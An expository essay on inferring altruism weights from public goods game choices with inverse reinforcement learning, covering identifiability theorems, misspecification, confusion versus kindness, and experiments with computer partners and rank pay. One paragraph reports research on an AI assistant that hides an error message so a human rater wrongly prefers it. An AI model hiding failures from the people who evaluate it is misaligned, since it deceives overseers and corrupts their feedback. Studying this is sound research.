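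A low β can have causes other than confusion. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute the apparent randomness in choices to things the agent knows and the observer doesn't, such as a passing need for cash. In much of the IRL literature, the randomness is error or a preference for varied behaviour. Both interpretations can lead to the same choice formula, so how well the formula fits can't establish whether a player who gives 40% of the time is making mistakes.

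### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL as a formal problem in 2000, worked out which reward functions are compatible with the behaviour of an agent that always chooses optimally. Amin and Singh restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P<sub>x</sub> hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes action x, and let P<sub>π</sub> hold the same probabilities for the observed policy. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The observed policy is optimal for R exactly when, for every action x,

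$$(P_\pi - P_x)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and multiplying the inverse by R gives the long-run value of each state under the observed policy. The inequality therefore requires the agent's chosen action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action would lead to.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, whatever the agent does. In the public goods game, this corresponds to a player who is indifferent to everybody's money and happens to keep her unit each time. Additional environments can't rule her out, because an indifferent agent may behave in any way. Amin and Singh exclude this case by definition, requiring a method to find the right reward only when the agent's true reward is not constant. This restriction seems reasonable, because only chance would lead an indifferent player to keep her money in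 every game where giving is expensive and give in every game where it is cheap. If the agent follows the β formula, the difficulty disappears, because an indifferent player would give half the time.

Once they set constant rewards aside, along with the choice of units, Amin and Singh show that well-chosen environments can remove the remaining ambiguity. The keep-or-give game has a simple version of this. A player who never makes mistakes gives whenever a is above

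$$\frac{1-m}{m(N-1)}$$

With N = 4 this threshold is 0.5 at m = 0.4, 0.25 at m = 0.57 and 0.125 at m = 0.73. An observer who knows that a lies between 0 and 1 can start at m = 0.4, choose each new m to halve the remaining range, and place a within 0.01 after seven games. Amin and Singh prove that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically in their general setting too, provided the observer can choose how actions lead from state to state. If the observer has to pick from a fixed menu of environments, picking the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best possible plan.

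These results depend on the agent choosing optimally in every environment. A selfish player with β = 0.68 gives 40% of the time at m = 0.4. If she gives the one time the observer runs that game, the search moves into the range above 0.5 and stays there. With a player who makes mistakes, the observer would have to repeat each game many times, and would still need to know that her most frequent choice was the one she preferred.

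### Separating present from future rewards

So far, each round of the game has been independent of the others. When a choice also affects later rounds, the observer has to separate what the player likes about giving from what she expects to gain by it.

One player, the investor, cares only about money. If each unit she gives leads the others to contribute 1⅓ units more between them in the next round, then at m = 0.4 this brings her 0.53, which is worth 0.48 to her in advance if γ is 0.9. Giving is then worth −0.6 + 0.48 = −0.12, and with β = 3.38 she gives 40% of the time. A second player, the giver, gets a pleasure worth 0.48 from the act of giving and attaches no value to the extra 0.53 when it arrives. Giving is also worth −0.12 to her, so she makes the same choices as the investor as long as the others respond in this way. Among partners who don't respond, the investor gives 12% of the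 time and the giver still gives 40%.

The general form of this substitution is

$$R_h(s,x) = R(s,x) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,x)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

where p(s′ | s, x) is the probability that action x leads from state s to state s′, and h is any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent receives part of the value of the next state in advance and pays it back on arrival, so its choices don't change. Computer scientists call this *reward shaping*. In the example, h is 0.53 in a round that follows a gift and zero otherwise.

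Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom this leaves when the agent makes errors of a known size. They studied an agent that follows the β formula with its long-run values in place of U, and takes its own future randomness into account. For any policy π that gives every action some chance, and for any function v of the states, exactly one reward function produces that policy and makes v the long-run value of each state:

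$$R(s,x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(x\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,x)\,v(s')$$

An observer who knows the policy perfectly can therefore still choose v freely. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

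Cao and colleagues then show that a second environment usually determines the reward function, up to a constant added everywhere. The observer watches agents with the same reward function under two discount factors, or under two sets of rules for how actions lead from state to state. If the two environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from that constant. The investor and the giver satisfy this condition if the observer sees each of them with partners who respond and with partners who don't. The last round of a game of known length also separates them, because no rounds follow it, so the discount factor is effectively zero.

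This result is stronger than Amin and Singh's, which recovers the reward only up to a constant and a choice of units, because it uses the agent's errors. An agent that never errs reveals only which option it prefers, but how often an agent with a known β errs also shows how strongly it prefers that option. Cao and colleagues assume, however, that the observer knows β, the discount factors and the consequences of each action, and that β is the same in both environments. A player who learns at different speeds in two games violates this last assumption, so the theorem does not apply.

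An observer can partly check the same theorem's assumptions, because there may be no reward function that fits both policies. If there is none, either the agents have different rewards or they don't choose as the model assumes. A close fit is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold. In the keep-or-give game, for example, two observed percentages will often yield some a and β even when the true β changed between the games.

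Cao and colleagues also show that one environment can be enough if it has a known end and the reward stays the same from round to round. The agent must be able to reach every state after the same number of steps, and its possible actions must vary enough in how long they keep it in each state. The observer then learns from how behaviour changes as the end approaches. This is risky with a player who is still learning, because her contributions may fall over the same rounds as she comes to understand the game. An observer who assumes a constant β would take that fall as a sign that she had been contributing to win her partners' goodwill.

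### How wrong the behavioural model can be

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how far an agent can depart from the assumed behavioural model before the inferred reward is wrong. They analysed the three most common models in IRL. In the *optimality* model, the agent never errs. In the *Boltzmann* model, the agent applies the β formula to the value of each action, assuming it will choose optimally afterwards. In the *maximum causal entropy* model, the agent benefits from randomness itself, as Cao and colleagues also assume.

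They first considered observers who have the right model. Under either of the noisy models, the data determine the reward up to two kinds of change. One is reward shaping, and the other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. Neither changes how the agent would rank its policies in that environment, so this ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. Under the optimality model, the data reveal less. They show which policies are best but, except in the very simplest environments, not how the others rank.

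The ambiguity becomes serious when the observer uses the inferred reward in a different setting. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both functions rank all policies identically, to 1, the largest difference possible. If actions have even slightly different consequences in the new environment, then for any observed behaviour, some of the reward functions that fit it perfectly in the original environment are at a distance of 1 from each other in the new one. The same holds for almost any change in the discount factor.

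This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, including very strange ones. In the keep-or-give game, the observer can apply a conclusion drawn at m = 0.4 to m = 0.8 only by assuming that the player's reward is her own money plus a times the others' money. Without a restriction like this, she might value one unit in the pot at m = 0.4 and detest it at m = 0.8. The restriction is reasonable, but the player's choices don't establish it, and a player who dislikes unequal outcomes would violate it.

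Skalse and Abate then considered observers who have the wrong model of how the agent chooses. Such an observer finds a reward function that would have produced the observed choices if the agent had followed the assumed model. They counted the error as harmless if this reward function always agrees with the true one in the respect that matters, either on which policies are best or on the ranking of all policies.

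An observer who uses the Boltzmann model will always be right about the best policies if the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The exact pattern of its mistakes doesn't matter. This generalises the limits found above, where a player who gave less than half the time at m = 0.4 had to have an a below 0.5 whatever her β. The observer can be sure of the whole ranking of policies only if the agent is a Boltzmann chooser and the observer is wrong about nothing except β. For the whole ranking under the maximum causal entropy model, the only error allowed is in how much the agent gains from randomness, while the optimality model allows no error at all.

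A wrong β is harmless here, although it was very damaging in the keep-or-give game, because on its own it only rescales the inferred values. If the true β is 0.68 and the observer assumes 3.38, the observer infers that giving is worth −0.12 to the player when it is really worth −0.6. All the inferred values are too small by a factor of five, but they are in the right order, since keeping is still better than giving. The harm comes when the observer also assumes that a unit of the player's own money is worth exactly 1 to her. The observer then attributes the 0.48 difference to altruism, with a = 0.4. At m = 0.8, this leads to a prediction of 93% giving when the true figure is 47%.

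Other errors are worse. None of the three models is robust to a wrong account of what actions lead to, or to a wrong discount factor unless actions have no effect on what comes next. Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors of these kinds can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. An observer who didn't realise that the investor's partners respond to her gifts would again conclude that a = 0.4, when the investor cares only about her own money.

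None of the models reliably tolerates small disturbances in the observed behaviour either. When a player is close to indifferent, a tiny change in her behaviour can reverse the preference the observer infers. If she gives 49% of the time, the observer concludes that she prefers to keep, and if she gives 51%, that she prefers to give.

These theorems concern guarantees, and an observer may infer an agent's values well without one. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who tested IRL with many models of human bias taken from psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. Improving a behavioural model can therefore be worthwhile even though no realistic model of a person will be exact.

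Even the mildest of the conditions can fail when a player is still learning. She may give more often than she keeps because she mistakenly thinks that giving earns her more, so her most frequent choice isn't the best one by her own standards. An observer using the Boltzmann model would then get the direction of her preference wrong. However, the way her choices change as she learns may provide information that the choices of a player who has finished learning don't.

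### Beliefs that look like altruism

A selfish player who wrongly believes that giving benefits her can make exactly the same choices as an altruist. For an altruist in a group of four, the value of giving is −1 + m(1 + 3a), which is −1 + 2.2m if a = 0.4. A selfish player who overestimates what she gets back from each unit by a factor of 2.2 also values giving at −1 + 2.2m. The two players give equally often at every m, so an observer couldn't tell them apart even after a hundred games with different returns.

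Changing the size of the group may distinguish the altruist from the confused player. With ten players and m = 0.4, more people benefit from each gift and the altruist gives 94% of the time. The confused player still gives 40% of the time if her error stays the same. But she may be counting 40% of what the others receive as her own. In that case her error grows with the group and she again behaves exactly like the altruist, so the observer has to measure her beliefs or remove the others' benefit from the game.

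Rawat and Rust discuss the general problem of inferring both preferences and beliefs from a policy, which contains too few numbers to determine both. By their count, an agent with two states and two actions has 11 unknowns across its rewards, beliefs and discount factor, but the observer sees only two probabilities. In their simplest illustration, an observer sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, which always fits perfectly. In the keep-or-give game, this method implies that a player who gives 40% of the time at m = 0.4 will also give 40% of the time at every other m.

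The observer therefore has to know something in advance about either the rewards or the beliefs. Most IRL methods take the beliefs as given and infer the rewards. Rawat and Rust note that this includes "model-free" methods, which never estimate how actions lead to outcomes. These methods use the outcomes that actually occurred, so they too assume rational expectations.

When the reward is obvious, researchers can instead infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server cares only about winning the game. With some assumptions about the form of the servers' beliefs, they inferred from the direction of the serves what each server believed about the chances of winning. They attributed poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. To an observer who assumed accurate beliefs, the same choices would have suggested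 that the players wanted something other than to win.

Sometimes the situation fixes the value of one option. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction, also described by Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops reading gets nothing more from the story, now or later. Setting the value of stopping to zero let them infer the values of the other choices. In the keep-or-give game, the observer similarly assumes that the unit a player keeps is worth exactly 1 to that player.

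Beliefs matter in the same way when people's judgements are used to train AI systems. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a person who compares two attempts by an AI assistant to install some software. Both attempts fail, but in one the assistant hides the error message. The person prefers that attempt because she thinks it may have worked. An observer who assumes that she saw everything would infer that she likes hidden errors, and would train the assistant to hide them. Lang and colleagues prove that if the observer knows what she believes from what she saw, her choices determine how much she values each course of events, up to a constant and a remaining ambiguity. This ambiguity vanishes in some situations, but in others it is large enough to make the result useless.

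The observer can apply a similar remedy in the public goods game by asking the player how much she expects to get back from each unit she gives. If β is 3.38, m is 0.4 and she gives 40% of the time, an answer of 0.4 implies that a = 0.4 and an answer of 0.88 implies that a = 0. This assumes that she acts on the belief she reports, but Burton-Chellew and Guérin's participants showed that people can answer questions about payoffs correctly and still contribute when nobody benefits.

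### Learning the values and the decision process together

An observer can't avoid these assumptions by inferring both the agent's reward and its way of choosing from the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this fails even if the observer prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as showing that, however much behaviour the observer sees, some degenerate explanations will always fit it without capturing what the agent wants.

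Suppose a player gives 40% of the time at m = 0.4 and 93% at m = 0.8. One explanation is that she has a = 0.4 and β = 3.38. Another is that she wants herself and the others to lose money but has β = −3.38, so she tends to choose the option she likes less. These two explanations predict the same choices in every possible game, because reversing the sign of both the reward and β leaves their product unchanged. She might also want nothing and give in these proportions out of habit, or she might be a perfect decision-maker whose only wish is to give in exactly these proportions.

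Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the habit or the peculiar wish, because the observer has to count the length of the whole explanation. A description of what the player wants and how she errs is enough to work out her policy, so the shortest description of the policy can't be much longer than that. The habit explanation consists of the policy and a short remark that she follows it regardless of what she wants. It is therefore about as simple as the true explanation and may be simpler.

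The argument is sound, but it applies to an observer who relies only on behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Lang and colleagues take it to show that further assumptions are needed, and some of these are mild. Anyone who accepts that people usually prefer more money for themselves to less can rule out the negative β, because the player would usually take the larger of two sums in a private choice. That expectation comes from what the observer already knows about people, not from the player's choices in the public goods game, and an observer of an unfamiliar kind of agent would have less of this knowledge.

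Another response is to model the agent's decision process in tasks where the reward is known, then use that model to infer the reward in tasks where it isn't. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps in 2019, and concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties. It also relies on the agent making the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks. For example, a player might make no mistakes with private sums of money but misunderstand a common pot.

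Both responses accept the theorem and bring in information from elsewhere. How much information is enough remains unsettled, particularly for agents that err systematically. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of such agents, or on telling whether their poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to find the best option.

### Conditions for inferring an altruism weight

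To recover a from how often a player gives, an observer needs all of the following conditions to hold.

- The player's reward has the form the observer assumes, here her own money plus a times the others'. If she dislikes being ahead instead, the a that fits two games may fail in a third.
- The value of at least one option is known. The observer assumes that a kept unit is worth 1 to her. If keeping it also makes her feel guilty, and the guilt is worth 0.48, a selfish player will look as if she had a = 0.4 at m = 0.4. A game at m = 0.8 would reveal the difference, because with β = 3.38 guilt would lead to 72% giving and altruism to 93%.
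- The games differ in what giving costs her relative to what it brings others. Changing m from 0.4 to 0.8 achieves this, and doubling every payoff does not.
- β is positive, and it is either the same in each game or measured separately in each. If β is positive but otherwise unknown, giving rates of 40% and 93% show only that a is between 1/12 and 1/2.
- The player knows the payoffs, or the observer knows what she believes about them. Otherwise a selfish player who overestimates her return by a factor of 2.2 will pass for an altruist with a = 0.4.
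- Her choice has no effect on later rounds, or the observer knows the effect. If each gift leads the others to contribute 1⅓ units more in the next round, a selfish player can again appear to have a = 0.4.
- The observer has enough choices to estimate the giving rate precisely. This is hardest near 50%, where it takes about 10,000 choices to put a player who gives 51% of the time two standard errors away from indifference.

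## Testing for avoidance of extreme choices

A selfish player in the standard game can err only by giving too much, so her mistakes look like generosity. Suppose she picks a whole number from 0 to 20 at random in 30% of rounds and gives nothing in the rest. Her random picks average 10, so her average contribution is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. The average would be the same in a population where 15% of players give all 20 units out of kindness and the rest give nothing.

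An observer can reverse the direction of these mistakes by raising m above 1. Each unit a player contributes then earns her more than a unit she keeps, so giving everything is the selfish choice. The same player now gives 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 units on average. An altruist who makes no mistakes gives 20, because giving is best for her as well as for the others.

But an altruist who picks at random in 30% of rounds also gives 17. Giving less than 20 is therefore a sign of mistakes or some other reason to hold back, not selfishness. The observer can also use the shortfall to estimate how much of the giving in the standard game is error. If the same people average 17 in the modified game and 8 in the standard one, random picks can account for 3 of the 8 units, and the other 5 need a different explanation.

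### The 2010 experiments

Kümmerli and colleagues ran this kind of test, using public goods games in which players would earn the most by contributing everything. *Mistakes explain 'cooperative' behaviour*, a 2010 news report on the study, describes four experiments with 168 people, who played in groups of four and chose how much of 40 units to contribute. Players contributed more when doing so earned them more, but their average contribution stayed significantly below 40 units. Between 66 and 94% of them saw their fellow players as competitors, even though everyone gained whenever anyone contributed.

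Kümmerli and colleagues argued that neither selfish nor prosocial preferences would lead people to hold money back in these games. They concluded that the simplest explanation was imperfect behaviour, caused by psychological drives that can keep people from being completely selfish or completely cooperative. Stuart West, one of the researchers, suggested that people may avoid extreme choices because a wrong one could have very bad consequences, or may apply everyday rules of thumb that work poorly in a laboratory.

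Burton-Chellew and West later analysed ten games with m above 1, involving 255 participants. The average first contribution was 66.1% of the maximum, compared with 49% in the 237 standard games. These two averages add up to 115%. They would add up to 100% if everyone were selfish and picked at random equally often in both kinds of game, because mistakes would raise the average in the standard games by as much as they lowered it in the games with m above 1.

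Both figures would result if about 68% of players chose at random, 17% were selfish and made no mistakes, and 15% gave everything in both kinds of game. These percentages are only illustrative, because the games differed in participants, group sizes and returns. The 15% could also include selfish players who wrongly believed that giving pays in the standard game. Even so, the calculation suggests that errors could explain most of the giving in first rounds, and kindness could explain some of the rest.

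An informed selfish player would switch from giving nothing to giving everything as m passed 1, but average contributions seem to change very little at that point. Van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020), in *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, tested twelve values of m from 0.367 to 0.833 with 648 online participants in groups of three. Contributions rose with m until about 0.7, then levelled off at around 63% of the endowment. At m = 0.833, giving a unit costs a player 0.17 and brings the other two 1.67 in total, so an informed player with an altruism weight above 0.1 would give everything.

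The comparison with the ten games is loose, partly because online participants tend to contribute more than people in laboratories. A mixture of full contributors and free riders could also average 63%. But an observer would expect similar averages on both sides of m = 1 if many players chose moderate amounts without working out what paid best.

*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* tested a game that people played only once and found no clear response to m. Doubling m from 0.4 to 0.8 changed average contributions by −0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). Van den Berg and colleagues did find a response in their first round, but their participants had already played two practice rounds, which may have helped them notice the incentive.

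### Other reasons to hold back

Spite could also explain the shortfall in the 2010 experiments, which may not come from a dislike of extremes. A spiteful player counts the others' losses as a gain. With four players and m = 1.2, a player who keeps a unit loses 0.2, but each of the others loses 1.2. She will keep everything if her altruism weight is below −1/18, so even slight spite is enough. Spite would fit the finding that most players saw the others as competitors, and Burton-Chellew and West accept that the first contributions in their ten games are consistent with either confusion or spite. The distribution of contributions would help to separate spite from a dislike of extremes, because a spiteful player who makes no mistakes gives nothing, whereas a player who dislikes extremes gives a moderate amount.

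A concern for fairness could also lead to moderate contributions. Suppose a player expects the others to give 10 each. Every unit she gives beyond 10 earns her 0.2 but puts her one unit further behind each of them. If the weight she places on being behind, w<sub>behind</sub>, is above 0.2, she will stop at 10. Kümmerli and colleagues' argument therefore counts against the explanation that players simply want others to earn more, but not against the explanation that they want equal earnings and expect little from their partners.

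Players may also learn slowly because the modified game is hard to learn from. With an endowment of 20 and m = 1.2, a player's own contribution can change her earnings by at most 4, while the other three players' contributions can change them by up to 72. In the standard game with m = 0.4, the figures are 12 and 24. A player in the modified game may therefore play many rounds without noticing that contributing raises her earnings.

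Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions in the ten games had a stronger upward trend when players had more influence over their own earnings. Learning predicts this, but a fixed dislike of extremes doesn't. A concern for fairness might also predict it, since a higher m increases a player's influence and leads more of the fair-minded players to give everything, which the others may then match.

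Even if players were proven to dislike extremes, they could still be kind in other games. Suppose two players both move 30% of the way from their preferred contribution towards the middle of the scale. One is selfish, and the other is an altruist who would like to give everything in either game. Both give 17 when m is above 1, but in the standard game the selfish player gives 3 and the altruist still gives 17. We therefore couldn't tell them apart from the modified game alone.

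Kümmerli and colleagues themselves urge caution about drawing evolutionary conclusions from the absolute level of cooperation in a particular treatment. Burton-Chellew made a similar concession about later experiments. Narain's *Confusion about money* quotes him as saying that the results did not necessarily mean humans are selfish, only that they could not support claims of altruism in these laboratory games.

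### Putting the best choice inside the range

Experimenters can also design a game in which the selfish choice lies between the two ends of the scale. A player can then err in either direction, and a dislike of the end points alone gives her no reason to deviate from the selfish choice. *Voluntary contributions to a public good* (Keser, 1996) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which people still contributed significantly more than the selfish amount, much as they do in standard games. This makes a dislike of end points a less convincing explanation for giving, but it doesn't rule out random error, because random picks still raise the average if the selfish choice is below the middle of the scale.

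Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, used a game that shows how this works. Four players each have 20 tokens, and a player who contributes g while the others contribute G in total earns

$$\pi = 1.18\,(20-g) - 0.03\,(20-g)^2 + 0.4\,(g+G)$$

The squared term makes each extra token she keeps worth less than the one before. She earns the most by keeping 13 tokens and contributing 7, whatever the others do. Contributing g tokens instead costs her 0.03(g − 7)², so giving 10 costs her only 0.27. Changing 1.18 to 0.82 would raise her highest-earning contribution to 13.

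This game can also reveal degrees of altruism that the standard game hides. Each token she contributes brings the other three 1.2 between them, so a player with altruism weight a does best by contributing

$$g = 7 + 20a$$

until she reaches the maximum of 20. With a = 0.1 she gives 9, whereas in the standard game she would give nothing. A spiteful player with a = −0.1 gives 5, which leaves her and everyone else worse off than if she had given 7.

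The table compares an altruist who makes no mistakes with a selfish player who picks at random in 30% of rounds. In the last two games, the experimenter changes the maximum contribution but not what a given contribution costs.

| Selfish choice | Permitted range | Selfish player with 30% random picks | Altruist with a = 0.1 and no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–20 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0–20 | 7.9 | 9 |
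| 13 | 0–20 | 12.1 | 15 |
| 20 | 0–20 | 17.0 | 20 |
| 7 | 0–10 | 6.4 | 9 |
| 7 | 0–40 | 10.9 | 9 |

A selfish choice of 13 gives a particularly clear test, because random error lowers the average below 13 and altruism raises it above. When the selfish choice is 7, cutting the range to 0–10 also separates error from altruism. The altruist still gives 9, but the selfish player's average falls from 7.9 to 6.4 because her random picks now average 5.

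A real player may be both kind and error-prone. If she has a = 0.1 and picks at random in 30% of rounds, she averages 9.3 when the selfish choice is 7 and 13.5 when it is 13. Her average rises by 4.2 when the selfish choice rises by 6, so the observer can infer that she responded to the payoffs in 4.2/6 = 70% of rounds. Random picks contribute 3 units to the average of 9.3. Subtracting them and dividing by 0.7 gives 9, the amount she aims for when the selfish choice is 7, which implies that a = 0.1.

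We can use these averages to tell altruism from imperfect play, but not to tell one kind of imperfect play from another. A selfish player who always goes 30% of the way from the best choice to the middle of the range has exactly the same averages as the random picker in all six games. So does a selfish player who began in the middle and has so far covered 70% of the distance to the best choice.

The observer can tell these three apart from their individual choices. When the selfish choice is 13, the random picker gives exactly 13 in about 71% of rounds and occasionally gives 0 or 20. The player drawn to the middle gives about 12 every time. The learner may also give 12 at first, but she moves to 13 as she gains experience, while the other two keep behaving as before. If the experimenter then extends the range to 40, the random picker still gives 13 in most rounds, the player drawn to the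 middle moves up to about 15, and the experienced learner has no reason to change.

Repeated play in the standard game is less informative. *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality* (2024) describes contributions as stabilising at a lower level over time. A constant rate of random error, a lasting tendency to choose middle amounts or a lasting concern for others could each explain the remaining giving.

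Fallucchi and colleagues found evidence that many conditional cooperators do understand the payoffs. They repeated Fischbacher and Gächter's questions about responses to the others' contributions in four games. Two were the standard game and the game described above. In the other two, a player's best choice depends on the others' average contribution. As that average rises, the best choice falls from 9 to 4 in one game and rises from 4 to 11 in the other.

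About a quarter of the participants were "strong" conditional cooperators, who matched the others' average almost exactly in the standard game. In the other games, most of them matched only when this benefited the group. For example, when the selfish choice was 7, they would give 12 if the others averaged 12, but 7 if the others averaged 3, because matching 3 would have cost both them and the group money. Neither random error nor a pull towards the middle would make participants change their rule exactly where matching becomes harmful.

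The same result makes a dislike of unequal earnings less plausible for this group. If the others gave 3 each, a player with w<sub>behind</sub> = 0.5 would give about 5, accepting a small loss to reduce the gap. Most strong conditional cooperators didn't do this. Fallucchi and colleagues think these players were following a social norm of cooperation. If so, they should also give everything when m is above 1, even with stingy partners, because holding back would then harm everyone.

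This is good evidence of informed cooperation by most of one group, but that group made up only a quarter of the participants. In earlier experiments with the standard game, Fallucchi and other colleagues also identified a type of player who gives about half of her endowment regardless of what the others give. A strong tendency to choose middle options would produce this behaviour, but so would a personal rule of giving half.

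### Compromises between products

In 1989 Itamar Simonson described a similar tendency in consumers, the *compromise effect*, in which a product becomes more popular when it is the middle option. Suppose half of a shop's customers buy an £8 bottle of wine and half buy a better one at £12. The shop then adds an even better bottle at £20. If the £12 bottle's share of sales then rises above half, it has become more attractive because it is now a compromise.

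This could not happen if customers chose according to the β formula with fixed values for each bottle. Under that formula, a new option takes sales from all the existing ones in equal proportion, so the £8 and £12 bottles would still sell equally well. Random error of the usual kind therefore can't explain the compromise effect. The attractiveness of an option depends on what else is available, just as a player drawn to the middle gives more when the experimenter lengthens the range.

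Simonson found that the effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. A middle option is easy to defend, since the buyer can say she considered both price and quality. Similarly, a player who gives half of her endowment can say she considered both herself and the group. If she is unsure how much the others' money matters to her, giving half could be a sensible response and not a mistake.

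This explanation works less well when m is above 1, because a player's own earnings and the group's then do not conflict. But a player may still believe that they do. The 66 to 94% of Kümmerli and colleagues' participants who saw the others as competitors may have been compromising between interests that did not actually conflict.

### Fitting a model that leaves out the middle

An observer whose IRL model has no term for a pull to the middle can mistake that pull for altruism. Suppose a selfish player goes 30% of the way to the middle and therefore gives 3 in every round of the standard game. The observer assumes that she follows the β formula with β = 1 and values her own money plus a times the others'. Her choices are most probable under this model when a is about 0.26, the value at which the model's average contribution is also 3.

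The error becomes serious when the observer uses this estimate to make predictions. With a = 0.26 and m = 0.7, giving a unit should be worth about 0.25 to her, and the model predicts an average contribution of 16.6. But giving still loses her money, so the selfish choice is zero and she gives 3, as before.

Checking the fitted model against her individual choices would have given a warning. In the standard game, the model predicts that she will give nothing in 25% of rounds and exactly 3 in only 11%, but she gives 3 every time. Skalse and Abate's guarantee for this type of model doesn't apply, because it requires the agent to take its best action more often than any other, and she never takes hers.

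Adding a game in which giving everything is the selfish choice can correct the estimate. At m = 1.6, each unit contributed earns her 0.6, as much as it costs her at m = 0.4. She gives 17, and the only values that reproduce both averages are a = 0 and β = 0.47. The model is still wrong about how she errs, but its mistakes in the two games cancel out. They don't cancel if the second game has m = 1.2. The model predicts more errors when only 0.2 per unit is at stake, so the fit explains her steady 17 partly by altruism, with a = 0.08.

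A more flexible model can make the problem worse. If the observer allows the reward to be any function of the amount contributed, the model will fit her choices perfectly by assigning the highest reward to giving exactly 3. When the experimenter extends the range to 40, the model will still predict 3, but the middle is now 20 and she gives 6.

A better approach is to represent the pull explicitly. The observer can subtract a penalty from the utility of each contribution, which grows with its distance from the middle of the range, c:

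$$U(g) - \kappa\,(g-c)^2$$

Here κ is the strength of the pull. In the standard game with c = 10, the player's preferred contribution is

$$g = 10 - \frac{0.6 - 1.2a}{2\kappa}$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 20. A contribution of 3 is consistent with a selfish player who has κ = 0.043, but also with a partial altruist who has a = 0.25 and κ = 0.021. At m = 1.6, the selfish player gives 17 and the partial altruist gives 20, so the second game can separate them if the pull is equally strong in both.

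## Testing for prosocial motives with computer partners

A selfish player who overestimates her return from each contributed unit by a factor of 2.2 gives exactly as often, at every m, as an informed altruist with a = 0.4. An experimenter can tell them apart, without changing what either earns, by replacing the other players with computer programs. Each program contributes to the pot and the player collects her share as before, but nobody else gains from what she gives. In the keep-or-give game with m = 0.4 and β = 3.38, both players give 40% of the time when their partners are people. With programs, the altruist gives 12% of the time, because her loss of 0.6 no longer benefits anyone else, while the confused player still gives 40% of the time.

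If a player understands the payoffs and has the same β in both conditions, the observer can calculate her altruism weight from the log-odds of giving, L. With N = 4 and m = 0.4,

$$a = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{L_{\text{people}}}{L_{\text{programs}}}\right)$$

The altruist's log-odds are −0.41 with people and −2.03 with programs, which gives a = 0.4. The observer doesn't need to know β, because β multiplies both log-odds and cancels.

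Experimenters usually take the simpler approach of treating the average contribution to programs as confusion, subtracting it from the average contribution to people, and attributing the difference to social motives.

### Assumptions behind the subtraction

Let S be the amount that social motives add to contributions, and let K be the amount that comes from confusion, which may differ between the two conditions. Let H be whatever players give to programs for reasons other than confusion. Then the difference between the two averages is

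$$C_{\text{people}} - C_{\text{programs}} = S + (K_{\text{people}} - K_{\text{programs}}) - H$$

The difference equals S only if players are equally confused in both conditions and H is zero. H will be above zero if some players don't believe that their partners are programs, or if they bring a habit of helping or matching others into a game where it helps nobody. In either case, the subtraction understates how kind people are. If the game is easier to understand when partners are programs, K is smaller in that condition, and the subtraction overstates it.

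The equation also assumes that kindness adds the same amount whether or not a player is confused, which is doubtful. In the keep-or-give game, an altruism weight of 0.1 raises an informed player's rate of giving from 12% to 16%. For the player who thinks she gets back 0.88 for every unit she gives, the rate rises from 40% to 50%, because she is closer to indifferent between keeping and giving. A player who thinks she gets back 2 for every unit gives 97% of the time without kindness and 98% with it. Her choices would be almost the same with people and programs, so the observer would learn almost nothing about whether she cares for others.

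### Payment by rank

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to separate kindness from confusion without computer partners. He had 120 students play ten rounds in groups of five, with 60 tokens each and m = 0.5. A computer regrouped them at random after every round, so they could not build a reputation.

Forty of the students played the regular game. Another 40 played the same game, but Andreoni paid them by how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Students still earned the most by contributing nothing, but the total payment was now fixed, so the group could not gain from cooperation. Andreoni therefore treated any giving that remained as confusion. The last 40 saw their ranks but received their ordinary earnings, so he could separate the effect of being paid by rank from the effect of seeing one's rank.

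In an average round, 72% of players gave something in the regular game, 57% when they saw their ranks but were paid as usual, and 26% when their pay depended on rank. Andreoni attributed the gap between the last two groups to kindness. The gap between the first two could reflect either kindness or confusion, because seeing a rank may make a player more competitive or may help her notice what giving costs. Averaging over rounds, he classed 43% of cooperative choices as kindness, 33% as confusion and 23% as either, and summed this up as about half kindness and half confusion.

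That summary depends on counting players instead of money. Players contributed 44% of their tokens in the regular game, 23% when they saw their ranks and 13% when they were paid by rank. By the same reasoning, kindness accounts for 23% of the tokens contributed in the regular game and confusion for 28%, and 48% could be due to either. The experiment therefore shows that both kindness and confusion exist, but their relative size remains very uncertain.

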